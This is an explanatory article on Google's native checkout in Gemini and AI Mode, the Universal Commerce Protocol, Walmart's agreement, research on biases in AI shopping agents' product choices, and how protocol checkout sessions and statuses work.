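# Instant checkout in Google's Gemini and AI Mode with Walmart, Wayfair and other retailers

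## What Google announced in January 2026 and what came before it

On 11 January 2026 Google announced that people in the United States would soon be able to buy from Walmart, Wayfair and other retailers in the Gemini app, its AI chatbot, and in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, without going to the retailer's website. Some product listings would have a "Buy" button. Shoppers would press it, review the order and pay with Google Pay. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, presented the plan in New York on the first day of the annual conference of the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade association.

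In *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, the abridged text of the speech, Pichai (2026) called the feature "native checkout". The news report *Google teams up with Walmart, others to enable shopping within Gemini AI* (2026) used the phrase "instant checkout", which is easy to confuse with Instant Checkout, OpenAI's separate feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, which dates from September 2025.

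Google also released the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) that day, the technical groundwork for the button. UCP is an open standard, a published set of rules by which an AI assistant and a shop's computers exchange product, cart, payment and order data. Handa and Gupta (2026), two heads of Google's shopping engineering, explained in *Under the Hood* that without a common standard, a retailer has to build a separate connection for every assistant it wants to sell through. Developers could download the protocol on 11 January, but nobody could use the button yet, and a fair amount of the press coverage missed the difference.

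### The Google products involved

The Gemini app is a general chatbot for web browsers and phones, and shopping is a fairly late addition to it. On 13 November 2025, Google's head of advertising and commerce announced in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) that all US users of the app were getting product listings, comparison tables, prices from across the web and places to buy. AI Mode offers much the same features inside Google Search. A person describes what they want in ordinary sentences, gets a written answer that includes products, and can ask follow-up questions. AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users by February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade site for search advertisers.

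Both products take their listings from the Shopping Graph, a database that Google has kept since 2021. Pichai said it holds over 50 billion product listings, with stock levels, prices and reviews, and that Google refreshes more than 2 billion of them every hour. Current data matters more for checkout than for search, because charging an outdated price costs someone money. EMARKETER's *Google brings checkout to AI mode as it races rivals* (2026), citing reporting by The Information, said that untidy product data had held back OpenAI's plan to offer in-app checkout for millions of merchants.

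Google Wallet stores a shopper's cards, and Google Pay charges them. Google explained on its help page for merchants that native checkout would use the card numbers and delivery details already saved in Google Wallet, so shoppers who had used Google Pay before would have little or nothing to type.

The merchant of record, which Google also calls the "seller of record", is the business that legally makes the sale and is responsible for the order, refunds and support. Under native checkout this is always the retailer, even though the purchase happens on Google's screen. If a lamp bought from Wayfair through Gemini arrives broken, the shopper contacts Wayfair. Google tells shoppers in its guide, *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, to contact the merchant to cancel an order or return an item. In its press release, Wayfair (2026) described the role as keeping charge of pricing, fulfilment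 and customer support.

### The buying feature of November 2025

In a November 2025 post, two months before the conference, Srinivasan introduced a different way for Google to buy things for people, which Google calls agentic checkout. ("Agentic" is the industry's word for AI that carries out tasks on a person's behalf.) The feature grew out of price tracking. A shopper picks an item, including its size and colour, and sets a maximum price. When the price falls within that budget, Google sends a notification. If the merchant takes part, the notification includes an offer for Google to place the order on the merchant's own website and pay with Google Pay. The first merchants were Wayfair, Chewy (pet supplies), Quince (clothing and household goods) and some shops that run on Shopify, whose software powers other businesses' online stores.

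Google automated the work on the merchant's site after the shopper had approved the purchase. Srinivasan promised that Google would always ask first and buy only after the shopper had confirmed the purchase and the shipping details. Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, quoted that promise but overstated the automation when it wrote that shoppers could tell Google to make the purchase "automatically" once the price was right.

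In both features, the shopper pays with Google Pay and the retailer is the seller. Agentic checkout, the November feature, buys the product on the retailer's website as a customer would. With native checkout, announced in January, Google's systems and the retailer's exchange the order details directly through the protocol, and the shopper sees only Google's screen. Agentic checkout is for someone who has already chosen a product and is waiting for the price to drop, while native checkout is for someone who is still asking questions and might buy on the spot.

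OpenAI and Microsoft let people pay inside a chatbot before Google did. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published their own standard and launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, and Microsoft followed with Copilot Checkout on 8 January 2026, three days before Pichai's speech, according to PPC Land's history of the protocol. Some of Google's partners were already selling through these rivals. Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, had been in ChatGPT since Instant Checkout's first day, and Walmart had announced a deal with OpenAI in October.

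### What Google promised, and who was behind it

The fullest statement of the plan is Google's blog post of 11 January, Srinivasan (2026), in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*. It contains these commitments:

- A checkout feature would come "soon" to eligible product listings in AI Mode and the Gemini app, for purchases from eligible US retailers.
- Shoppers would pay with Google Pay, using the payment and shipping details already in Google Wallet.
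- PayPal would "soon" become another way to pay.
- Google would work with retailers to expand globally "in the coming months", and over the same period to add related products, loyalty rewards and custom shopping experiences.
- Retailers would remain the sellers of record and could adapt the integration to their own needs.

This wording includes no date and uses "eligible" twice. In practice, the feature was for a small group of retailers. Google's merchant help page described it as open to select merchants, and others had to meet a set of requirements and then fill in a form to express interest.

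Pichai's speech made the plan sound further along than Srinivasan's blog post did. Pichai gave the example of a shopper looking for a suitcase from Monos, a luggage brand. Monos might offer a special price for new members or sign the shopper up to its loyalty scheme on the spot. It might suggest packing cubes to a returning customer at checkout. The shopper would then finish the purchase with a few taps on Google Pay. The example fairly described what the protocol was meant to allow, but Srinivasan's post said Google would add loyalty rewards and related products later. A retailer in the audience could easily have expected too much of the first version.

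The expansion abroad was slow. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*, a later 2026 post, still described checkout as expanding to Canada and Australia "in the coming months", with the United Kingdom to follow.

Google named five companies that had developed the protocol with it: Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. More than 20 others had endorsed it, including the retailers Best Buy, Flipkart, Macy's, The Home Depot and Zalando, and the payment companies Adyen, American Express, Mastercard, Stripe and Visa. Endorsement meant only public support for the standard. Google did not announce, for example, that shoppers would be able to buy from The Home Depot in Gemini. Amazon was on neither list. In its report on the Target and Walmart announcements, PPC Land (2026) identified Amazon's absence as the most significant competitive factor.

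Shopify is unusual among the five because it brings other companies' shops with it. In *The agentic commerce platform* (2026), Shopify named Monos and the clothing brands Gymshark and Everlane as merchants that "will soon sell" in AI Mode and the Gemini app. It also opened its product catalogue to brands whose online stores run on other software, so they too could sell through AI assistants.

### "Soon" and "now"

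The companies all described the new checkout as still to come. Walmart (2026) said in its press release that it and Google "share plans to launch" a new experience, and Pichai said in the same release that customers would "soon" be able to use it. David Guggina, chief e-commerce officer of Walmart US, told Bloomberg that customers would be able to buy on Gemini in the coming months (Kang, 2026, *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini*). A day later, Wayfair also said the checkout would be available "soon". Shopify wrote that selling on Google was "rolling out soon".

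Etsy and Target also used the future tense. On 15 January, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported Etsy's announcement that it would let US shoppers logged in to Google buy some of its items. ConsumerAffairs' *Target and Google are changing how you shop* gave Target's timing as "starting soon", and on 21 January HomePage News' *Target Partners With Google To Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) still reported that Target's customers "will soon be able" to buy this way.

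Some reporters described the feature as planned. Retail Dive (2026) accurately wrote that Walmart had "debuted plans", and Small (2026), in *Walmart Teams Up With Google’s Gemini to Let Shoppers Buy With AI*, noted that the companies had given neither a launch date nor financial terms. Other reports had headlines that presented the feature as already available, including iPhone in Canada's *Google Just Added a ‘Buy’ Button to AI Search* (2026), published on the day of the speech, and Android Authority's *Google’s new checkout protocol lets you buy products* (2026), published on 12 January. EMARKETER wrote in the first sentence of its article that shoppers would be buying "soon", but a few lines later called Walmart, Target and Shopify "the first companies to enable selling" in AI Mode.

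PPC Land later wrote, in its history of the protocol, that Target and Walmart switched on checkout in Gemini and AI Mode on 11 January. This is wrong. In Google's annual letter to advertisers, *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, dated 11 February, Srinivasan (2026) wrote that checkout was "rolling out now" for Etsy and Wayfair but still "coming soon" for Shopify, Target and Walmart. Walmart's release of 11 January mentioned only Gemini, not AI Mode.

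Srinivasan's January post probably added to the confusion because it covered several products at quite different stages, which a reporter working quickly on a Sunday could easily mix up. The protocol was available at once. Business Agent, a chatbot that answers questions in a retailer's voice within Google Search, was to go live the next day with Lowe's, Reebok and others. Direct Offers, which lets advertisers show a special discount in AI Mode, was a pilot. Checkout was due "soon", though the passage on it begins with "To start".

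On 11 January, an American shopper could ask the Gemini app or AI Mode for a carry-on suitcase under a certain price, compare the results and follow a link to a shop. They could also track the price of one suitcase and, if the merchant took part, have Google order it from the merchant's site when the price fell. Outside Google, they could buy from an Etsy seller inside ChatGPT. But they could not buy the suitcase from Walmart, Target, Wayfair, Etsy or a Shopify merchant directly in Gemini or AI Mode.

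The wait for checkout with Etsy and Wayfair was 31 days. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reported on 12 February that two search specialists, Glenn Gabe and Brodie Clark, had seen the feature working that day and the day before. It was not yet visible to the report's own writer, which is normal when Google releases a feature gradually. The feature reached Gemini on the web before the phone app, and Google's developer guide listed the web version with the note "app coming soon". Target's customers waited longer. Target's fact sheet (2026), updated on 18 June, says they can "now" buy in Google Search, AI Mode and the Gemini app, but gives no starting date.

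### What each side stood to gain

Retailers saw a chance to recover sales from the many people who fill an online cart and never pay. "Billions of dollars are left in carts every year," Srinivasan told reporters, according to Axios' *Google, Shopify and retailers push AI shopping standard*. Retailers told Axios that checkout is the most fragile part of a purchase, because every store has its own rules on payment, returns, loyalty points and delivery. A shopper who finds a rug in AI Mode might give up when they have to open a new site, create an account and type in a card number. Native checkout removes most of those steps. "We are collapsing the distance between 'I want it' and 'I have it,'" Guggina said of Walmart's aim in Axios' *Walmart expands AI-powered shopping with Google Gemini* (2026).

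Retailers also had a defensive reason to join. If people were going to ask chatbots what to buy, shops would want their goods in the answers. Etsy's product and technology chief, Rafe Colburn, expected conversational shopping to help people come across Etsy items more often, and hoped this would lead them to buy more often over time.

For most of its history, Google has sent shoppers to other companies' stores and earned its money from advertising. Native checkout gives it a place in the sale itself, because the shopper stays with Google until the order is complete. PYMNTS's *Google Aims at Merchants With Open-Source Universal Agentic Protocol* describes this as a shift in who controls the customer's journey, since checkout becomes a function of the AI system instead of a place the merchant owns. Google also faced rivals such as OpenAI. EMARKETER expected 63.3 million consumers to shop with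 AI assistants in 2026, and thought Google's strength in search could give it an early edge while OpenAI struggled to carry out its own plans.

Demand for these features is harder to tell. The software company Salesforce estimated, in a figure widely repeated at the conference, that AI had influenced $272 billion of retail sales worldwide over the holiday season, or 20% of the total. Axios overstated this when it wrote that AI "drove" those sales. "Influenced" can mean almost anything, and EMARKETER pointed out that retailers had used AI far more in customer service than in helping people shop. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether people want to pay inside a chatbot. In a more relevant survey of 4,500 shoppers by ChannelEngine, which Axios also cited, only 17% felt comfortable letting AI complete a purchase. But with native checkout the shopper reviews the order and presses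 the button, so some of the other 83% might not mind using it as a faster payment form.

When a customer pays on Google's screen, the retailer loses a visit to its website. Search Engine Journal gave the example of a shop that spends $30 on Google advertising to win a customer, who buys a product for $50. The shop may make nothing on that sale, but the advertising makes sense if the customer adds something else to the cart or comes back later. A shop can encourage both on its own site. If checkout on Google takes away those chances, $30 may be too much. Search Engine Land thought it an open question whether more completed purchases would make up for the lost traffic.

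Google said in its developer guide that retailers would keep all their customer data and relationships. Retailers need a name and address to ship an order, so they must receive some customer data, but in January it was unclear what else they would get. Search Engine Journal noted that the announcement did not explain how Google and the retailers would share data, what fees there would be, or how much retailers would learn about shoppers who looked at a product in AI Mode and did not buy it.

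## Walmart's agreement and how its products come up in Gemini

In its release of 11 January, Walmart described a shopping experience inside Gemini that went beyond a "Buy" button. Walmart would build the experience itself, and people would reach it through the Universal Commerce Protocol. Gemini would also "automatically include" products from Walmart and its members-only warehouse chain, Sam's Club, in its answers "when it's relevant". Google's public commitments on native checkout that day included nothing similar for the other retailers.

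### Camping gear and wine stains

In Walmart's example, a customer asks Gemini for advice on camping equipment for the spring, and the answer includes items from Walmart's inventory. Walmart also pointed out that people talk back and forth with Gemini, which creates more chances to show them products and services. Someone who starts by asking about tents may go on to ask about stoves and coolers, all of which Walmart sells.

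Kang gave a less obvious example in the Bloomberg interview with Walmart's David Guggina. Someone asks how to get a wine stain out of a rug, and may already own everything they need. Gemini would estimate whether they were likely to buy something, and its answer could then include links to related products at Walmart.

Google's system has to determine whether a question calls for products and, if so, whose products to show. Walmart's phrase "when it's relevant" covers the first decision but is little help with the second. If Walmart, Target and a local hardware shop all stock the same stain remover at about the same price, all three are equally relevant.

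"Automatically include" could mean only that Gemini can search Walmart's current stock and will consider it alongside other sellers' products, or it could mean that Walmart gets a place in every answer where it sells something suitable. Kang's account fits the first meaning better. If a customer asked about running shoes, Gemini would respond with items "including those sold at Walmart and Sam's Club if relevant", which implies that the same answer would include other sellers.

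### Linked accounts, range and delivery

If customers linked their Walmart or Sam's Club account, Walmart would suggest items to go with a purchase, based on what they had bought before online and in its stores. It would also combine the new order with anything already in their Walmart or Sam's Club cart. Members of Sam's Club and of Walmart+, the company's paid membership scheme, would keep their benefits.

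A customer who bought a tent in a Walmart store last summer and has charcoal in their online cart might ask Gemini for sleeping bags. Walmart could suggest a ground mat to go with the tent, and the customer could pay for everything, including the charcoal, in one order. Few online shops could match this, because few have years of purchase records from thousands of physical stores.

The initial product range was narrower than Walmart's release implied. Guggina told Bloomberg that it would cover clothing, food, entertainment and consumables such as detergent. Fresh and frozen food would come later, as would marketplace items, which outside sellers offer through Walmart's website.

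The exclusions make Walmart's delivery claims less impressive. Walmart promised to deliver hundreds of thousands of locally selected products in under three hours, and "as fast as 30 minutes" at best. Speed matters a great deal when someone is buying food for that night's dinner, but much of that food was excluded. Three-hour delivery is convenient for products such as camping lanterns, but seldom essential.

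The feature would launch first in the United States and later in other countries, but the companies gave no launch date. They also did not disclose the financial terms, so outsiders could not tell whether Walmart would pay Google a commission, a fixed fee or nothing. A commission on each sale would give Google a reason to show Walmart's products more often when someone asks about, for example, a wine stain.

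Walmart did not say whether Google would see a linked customer's purchase history, or how much of the Gemini conversation Walmart would receive. It did not publish general terms for outside AI agents until October, when it released *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026).

### Where the customer would pay

Reports differed on where the purchase would happen. Kang wrote that customers could fill a basket and buy "directly on Gemini", with Walmart handling the orders. Axios also wrote that they could fill a basket and buy without leaving the chat. But according to Customer Experience Dive (2026), a trade publication, the customer would complete the transaction "within Walmart's checkout environment".

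Both descriptions can be right if the customer stays in the Gemini window while Walmart runs the cart and the payment page inside it. Walmart's wording supports this, since it called the experience "built by Walmart" and placed the purchase in "the familiar Walmart and Sam's environments". Combining a new order with an existing Walmart cart is also much easier if Walmart runs the checkout.

The release never mentions Google Pay, although Google had made it central to its own plan. Walmart's American stores did not yet accept Google Pay for contactless payments. Google did not announce in-store support until August 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *Walmart finally supporting in-store tap to pay with Google Pay*. This is only a hint that Walmart's checkout in Gemini would not accept Google Pay, since a shop can accept a payment method online that it refuses in its stores.

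However, Google's February letter to advertisers listed Walmart, Shopify and Target as companies for which Google's own checkout was "coming soon". Google may have been using "checkout" loosely for any purchase that runs over the protocol, or Walmart may have planned to offer both kinds. Walmart probably meant to run the payment page itself, as Customer Experience Dive said, while keeping the customer inside Gemini, as Kang and Axios said. According to Albu (2026), in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*, Walmart settled on that design in March, when it decided to put its shopping assistant, Sparky, inside Gemini and take payment in its own system.

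Native checkout, the version for other shops, keeps the order form and payment on Google's own screen. According to Google's guide for shoppers, those who link their accounts there let Google see their loyalty information and manage their orders, and get points and member prices in return. Walmart instead planned to use its own customer records and make the suggestions itself. Retailers using native checkout have less control over the step before payment, when shops like to suggest a second item. Walmart would have kept that control, so the worry about losing extra sales applied less to Walmart than to the others.

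### What Google says about ranking

Gemini takes its product information from the Shopping Graph, and retailers and brands supply much of that information themselves. They upload names, descriptions, prices and pictures through tools such as Merchant Center, as explained in Google's *Sources of shopping info*. On the same page Google gives its nearest thing to a rule on paid placement: ranked lists in "AI Overviews and more aren't sponsored". (AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results.)

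"And more" presumably covers the Gemini app, but Google does not name the app there. "Sponsored" is also fairly narrow. It clearly applies when a retailer pays to move up a list, but it may not cover a commission on completed sales or an agreement that Gemini will always consider one retailer's stock.

Google gives more detail about its older Shopping tab, where it ranks listings by default by their relevance to the search terms and also uses the shopper's recent activity. It says an advertiser's payment may influence the position of offers labelled "Sponsored". Retailers can also buy labelled space around AI answers. Morris, who works in marketing, describes formats that Google presented to advertisers in 2026 in *AI Shopping Ads Don’t Reward Bids. They Reward Proof*, which is written for advertisers. They include a sponsored listing with a short explanation by Gemini of why the product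 suits the search. These formats, like the sponsored discounts that Google was testing in AI Mode, are advertisements in Search, so they are not evidence that a shop can pay for a place in the Gemini app.

Google doesn't explain on its help pages how Gemini chooses between shops that sell the same product. Price, delivery time, distance to the nearest store and customer ratings could count, and Google says it can also personalise recommendations. Walmart did not claim in its release that Gemini would place it above Target or Amazon, though Google has not ruled this out on its help pages.

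### Experiments on what AI models choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI model pick one product over another. They built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings for one type of product, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. The researchers told the model to buy one for a typical person.

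The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types. In each version they shuffled the products' positions, changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products a label such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because these advantages were assigned at random, a difference in how often a model bought a product must come from the advantage, not the product's quality.

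To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a standard model of choice. Each product *j* has a score *U*, which goes up or down with its position, price, rating and labels, and the probability that the AI picks it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / [exp(*U*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*U*<sub>8</sub>)].

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" label added about 1.90 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 6.7. If Gemini would buy a product 10% of the time without the label, it would buy it about 43% of the time with the label.

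The table shows how several changes would affect such a product. Allouah and colleagues report the figures in the first three rows, and the last row follows from their price estimates.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
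| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being bought with all three models. Advertising can still help a product, because an advertisement usually also buys a better position, and position had a large effect. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned strongly to the first column, Claude to the middle two, and Gemini to the third and fourth. By the study's estimates, if all eight products were identical, Gemini would buy the one in its best position about 20% of the time and the one in its worst about 6%.

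Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to what an assistant receives from a retailer's computers. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much. Sellers could also influence the models' choices through product descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash bought a product 4.8 percentage points more often on average after another AI rewrote its description, but the rewrite made no clear difference in three-quarters of the tests across all the models.

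People have similar weaknesses, but apparently much milder ones. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. In each trial, a model put one of two comparable products in the cart. The researchers varied price, rating and viewing order, and sometimes added a persuasive line, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. They also gave 30 people the same kind of choice. Viewing order shifted the people's choices by 4 percentage points, ratings by 5, price by 9.4 and the persuasive lines by 9.9. Some effects on the models exceeded 90 points. Thirty people is a small sample, but chance in who was recruited is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

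Newer models may show some of these biases but not others. In the shopping tests in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing the position of the products moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only about two points, but telling it that many other people had chosen a product cut its accuracy by more than 20 points. Even a minor update can change the result. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored products in the bottom row, while the official version that replaced it favored the top row. An estimate for a 2025 model is therefore a poor guide to what a shopper saw in Gemini in late 2026.

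### Does the name "Walmart" help?

In the mock shops, the models chose between products within one store, so the results can't show whether a model favours one retailer over another. Khan, Amani and colleagues tested this more directly in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), using twelve models, none of them Gemini. They paired product descriptions with the same meaning, attached the names of different shopping sites and asked the models to choose. The site's name affected the choice, and the effect varied by product. The models chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics, but only 51% of the time for groceries. If Gemini behaves the same way, Walmart's name might help its camping food more than its laptops.

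The most relevant evidence on Walmart comes from *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model received 1,500 shopping requests and could search the live web. It saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, a short extract and a web address, and selected the ones it judged suitable.

Song and colleagues compared only items from the same search that met the same requirements, such as colour, size and price limit, because Walmart might just have had better products. A separate AI model judged whether items met the requirements without seeing where they came from. Walmart's items might also have been placed higher in the results, so the researchers reran each search with the list rotated until every item had appeared once in every position. The score they calculated for each website is how many percentage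 points more often the model would select its items than those of an average website.

All twelve models favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave Walmart +11, eBay +12, Amazon +6 and Target roughly zero. So a Walmart product had an edge over an equally suitable one from Target, at least in this test.

The +11 compares Walmart with the average website in the shopping searches. Those websites include YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, all of which Gemini scored below −20, so Walmart leads partly because it sells products. The comparison with Target is more informative, and it shows a real but moderate gap.

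Song and colleagues also tested whether a website's name itself affects which product a model selects. They paired items from a website the model favoured with items from one it avoided, then swapped the web addresses and left the titles and descriptions unchanged. Gemini 3.7 Flash selected the same product 38.5 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from the favoured site, which shows that the source label has an effect of its own. But many of the sites that models avoided were social networks, so the figure is weak evidence of what would happen if a Target product carried Walmart's name.

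A model can have a preference like this without anyone paying for it. When a request set a price limit and the search result showed no price, some models' stated reason for choosing a favoured site was that it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested this way, which did not include Gemini. Walmart has advertised low prices for decades, and the training data of a model that learned from the web will include a lot of that advertising.

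Training can produce the same effect with invented shop names. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which one made-up shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good.

Gemini's +11 is therefore poor evidence that the January agreement influenced the model. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also favoured Walmart, and Gemini's preference was among the three weakest of the twelve. If Google had tuned the model to favour its partner, the number would probably be higher. However, the Gemini app's own product search, which is separate from the language model, might give Walmart special treatment. The experiment would have missed this because Song and colleagues used a commercial search service instead of the Shopping Graph.

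### From the experiments to the Gemini app

The Gemini app and the model behind it can give quite different results. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to the Gemini website and, within a fraction of a second, to the developer version, the kind most researchers use. They asked each question three times. On average, the two versions shared only 14.8% of their cited websites, and in 43.4% of the comparisons they shared none.

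The Gemini website's answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. On average, 29% of the products across the two answers appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because their method counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a single screenshot is almost worthless as evidence about favouritism, whether it shows Gemini recommending a Walmart tent or leaving Walmart out.

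This audit could not have detected the Walmart agreement either. In September 2026, the researchers connected without logging in from the Netherlands, where Google does not offer shopping in Gemini.

To test this properly, researchers would use the app in the United States and ask the same questions many times, with and without a linked Walmart account. They would count how often Walmart appeared when Target or Amazon had the same product in stock at the same price. They would also need answers from before the launch for comparison, and their questions should include the wine stain, where an unrequested product would be easiest to spot. Google is in a far better position to count. Its *Insights for AI-powered shopping experiences coming soon* (May 2026) announced a Merchant Center report on how shoppers discover a brand's products in AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app, including the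 brand's "share of voice". A brand could use such figures to see how often it comes up, but not why Gemini picked one shop's tent over another's.

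## The first live purchases and how checkout works

Native checkout opened to the public around 11 February 2026, with items from Etsy and Wayfair. Srinivasan's letter to advertisers, published that day, showed a Wayfair purchase in AI Mode in four phone screens: a shopper's question, a product listing with a button to buy, a page headed "Review your order" and a page headed "Order complete". The two search specialists cited by Search Engine Roundtable had seen the feature themselves, so Google is not the only source for the date.

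A week earlier, checkout was still a plan. On 4 February, Elizabeth Warren's Senate office published *Sen. Warren wants to know what Google Gemini's built-in checkout means* (2026), an account of her letter to Pichai about shoppers' data. The account described buying in Gemini as something Google would "soon" allow.

PPC Land's mistaken claim that Target and Walmart went live on 11 January probably came from its own earlier reporting. *Target and Walmart bring checkout directly into Google's AI assistant* opens with the two retailers announcing integrations that "allow consumers to browse inventory and complete purchases". The present tense was misleading, and PPC Land's later history reported the announcement as a launch. The earlier article also carelessly attributes to Target a promise of purchases in "the familiar Walmart and Sam's environments", a phrase from Walmart's press release.

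### One purchase as the shopper sees it

Suppose a shopper on the Gemini website asks for a desk lamp that suits a small desk. Gemini shows a selection of products, and some of the listings, including one from Wayfair, have a "Buy" button. Pressing it opens a checkout page with the shopper's card and delivery address already filled in from Google Pay. The shopper looks over the order and presses "Pay with GPay". According to Google's guide for shoppers, the merchant sends the confirmation email and any later messages about the order.

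The checkout page has to show much of what a shop's own would: the price with tax and delivery, the choice of delivery speeds, the shop's return policy and any legally required product warning, such as California's notices about harmful chemicals. After the purchase, the shopper sees a "Contact Merchant" link. Google builds this link from support details that the shop has to provide in advance, according to Google's developer guide *Prepare your Merchant Center account*.

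If a lamp bought from Wayfair is the wrong colour, Wayfair handles the return as the seller, and the refund goes back to the card used to pay, according to Google's *Pay on an app or website*. For a wrong or duplicate charge, Google also tells the shopper to contact the merchant first. If the merchant does not help, the shopper can ask their bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback).

Target's version adds a sign-in step. In its June 2026 fact sheet, Target told shoppers to press "Buy", sign in to their Target account and then confirm the purchase. In return, they could use promotions, collect loyalty rewards and pay with Target's own store card through Google Pay. They could also switch to Target's website to finish the purchase. The sign-in was probably Target's choice, because guest checkout, which needs no store account, is the default in Google's developer guide. For shoppers who have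 forgotten their Target password, signing in brings back a little of the trouble that native checkout was supposed to remove.

### How Google finds out what a shop can do

Before Google can place an order, it has to check what the shop's system can handle. Under the protocol, each shop publishes a profile, a file at a standard location on its website that any AI assistant can read. The profile lists the payment methods the shop accepts and its "capabilities", the jobs its system can do for an assistant.

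Handa and Gupta demonstrated this with an imaginary flower shop. The shop's profile lists three capabilities: checkout, discounts and fulfilment, which covers delivery. For payment it lists Google Pay, Shopify's Shop Pay and a dummy method for testing. Each entry's version is a date, and the first release of the checkout capability is 2026-01-11.

The assistant also has a profile, and includes its location in every request to the shop. The shop then compares the two profiles. For each capability, PPC Land explains, it picks the newest version that both sides support, and drops the capability if they share none. Some capabilities extend others, and the shop also drops any extension whose parent has been removed. It repeats this check until there is nothing left to remove.

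Discounts, for example, are an extension of checkout. An assistant that supports checkout but not discounts can still sell the flowers, but the customer cannot use a discount code. If the assistant supports discounts but not checkout, neither feature is available, because a discount has to apply to a sale. Either way, engineers at the two companies don't have to discuss which features to switch on.

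An assistant must also check that a capability's definition comes from the organisation named in it. Otherwise, a stranger could publish a false definition of "checkout" under the protocol's name. PPC Land points out that this check proves who published a definition, but not that the publisher is honest.

### The flower-shop order

After reading the profile, the assistant in Handa and Gupta's demonstration orders one bouquet of roses. It sends the shop a product code, a quantity and the buyer's name and email address, but no price. The shop opens a checkout session, its record of a purchase in progress, and returns a price of 3500. The protocol gives prices in the currency's smallest unit, here cents, so the bouquet costs $35.00.

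The assistant then sends the order again with the discount code 10OFF. The shop looks up the code, finds that it takes 10% off, and does the calculation:

3500 × 10% = 350

3500 − 350 = 3150

Its reply lists a subtotal of 3500, a discount of 350 and a total of 3150, all in cents, so the customer would pay $31.50. The reply also includes the discount code, so the assistant can show the customer why the price fell.

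Using whole cents prevents small errors, because computers often store decimal fractions such as 0.1 only approximately. Some amounts still need rounding. For example, a ten per cent discount on $34.99 is 349.9 cents, which must be rounded to 349 or 350. The shop does all the arithmetic and the assistant only displays the result, so their totals should match.

The shop's records also override the assistant's product details. In the demonstration, the assistant calls the item "Red Rose", and the shop's reply corrects this to "Bouquet of Red Roses". An AI model's mistake about the price would make no difference either, because the shop doesn't take the price from the model.

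The demonstration is simpler than a real sale, with no tax or delivery charge, and it stops before payment. The shop also marks the order as ready to complete without a delivery address, which a florist would need.

### From "Buy" to the final total

A fuller example appears in Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, a guide for developers. It dates from later in 2026, so some details may differ from the February version. The customer orders running shoes for $100 and a T-shirt for $25. (Google's shoppers could not buy two items at once until it added carts.)

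When the customer starts checkout, Google sends the shop the two product codes and part of an address (Sunnyvale, California, and a ZIP code), which is enough to estimate the tax and delivery cost. The table shows the shop's reply and its new figures after the customer switches to an address in nearby Mountain View.

| | Sunnyvale | Mountain View |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes and T-shirt | $125.00 | $125.00 |
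| Service and recycling fees | $5.49 | $5.49 |
| Ground delivery | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Estimated tax | $10.50 | $11.20 |
| Total | $145.99 | $147.69 |

Google sends the shop the customer's name, email address, phone number and street address only when the customer presses "Pay with GPay". The shop recalculates tax and delivery, this time with the full address, and confirms that it has everything it needs. Google then sends the payment details in a separate request.

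This partly answers how much retailers would learn from people who did not buy, which the January announcement left open. In Google's example, if the customer gives up at the checkout page, the shop knows that somebody near a certain ZIP code considered a pair of shoes and a T-shirt, but not who it was. If the customer has linked their store account, the shop can recognise them.

### When something is missing

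Each time the shop replies, it also sends a status that tells Google what to do next. There are six, with their definitions in the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* (2026):

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| incomplete | Information is missing or wrong, and Google should try to supply it |
| requires_escalation | The customer has to do something on the shop's own site |
| ready_for_complete | The shop has all it needs, and Google can place the order |
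| complete_in_progress | The shop is processing the order |
| completed | The shop has accepted the order |
| canceled | The session has expired or is no longer valid |

A simple purchase goes from "incomplete" to "ready_for_complete", then to "completed". If the customer doesn't finish, the session expires after six hours unless the shop has set a different limit.

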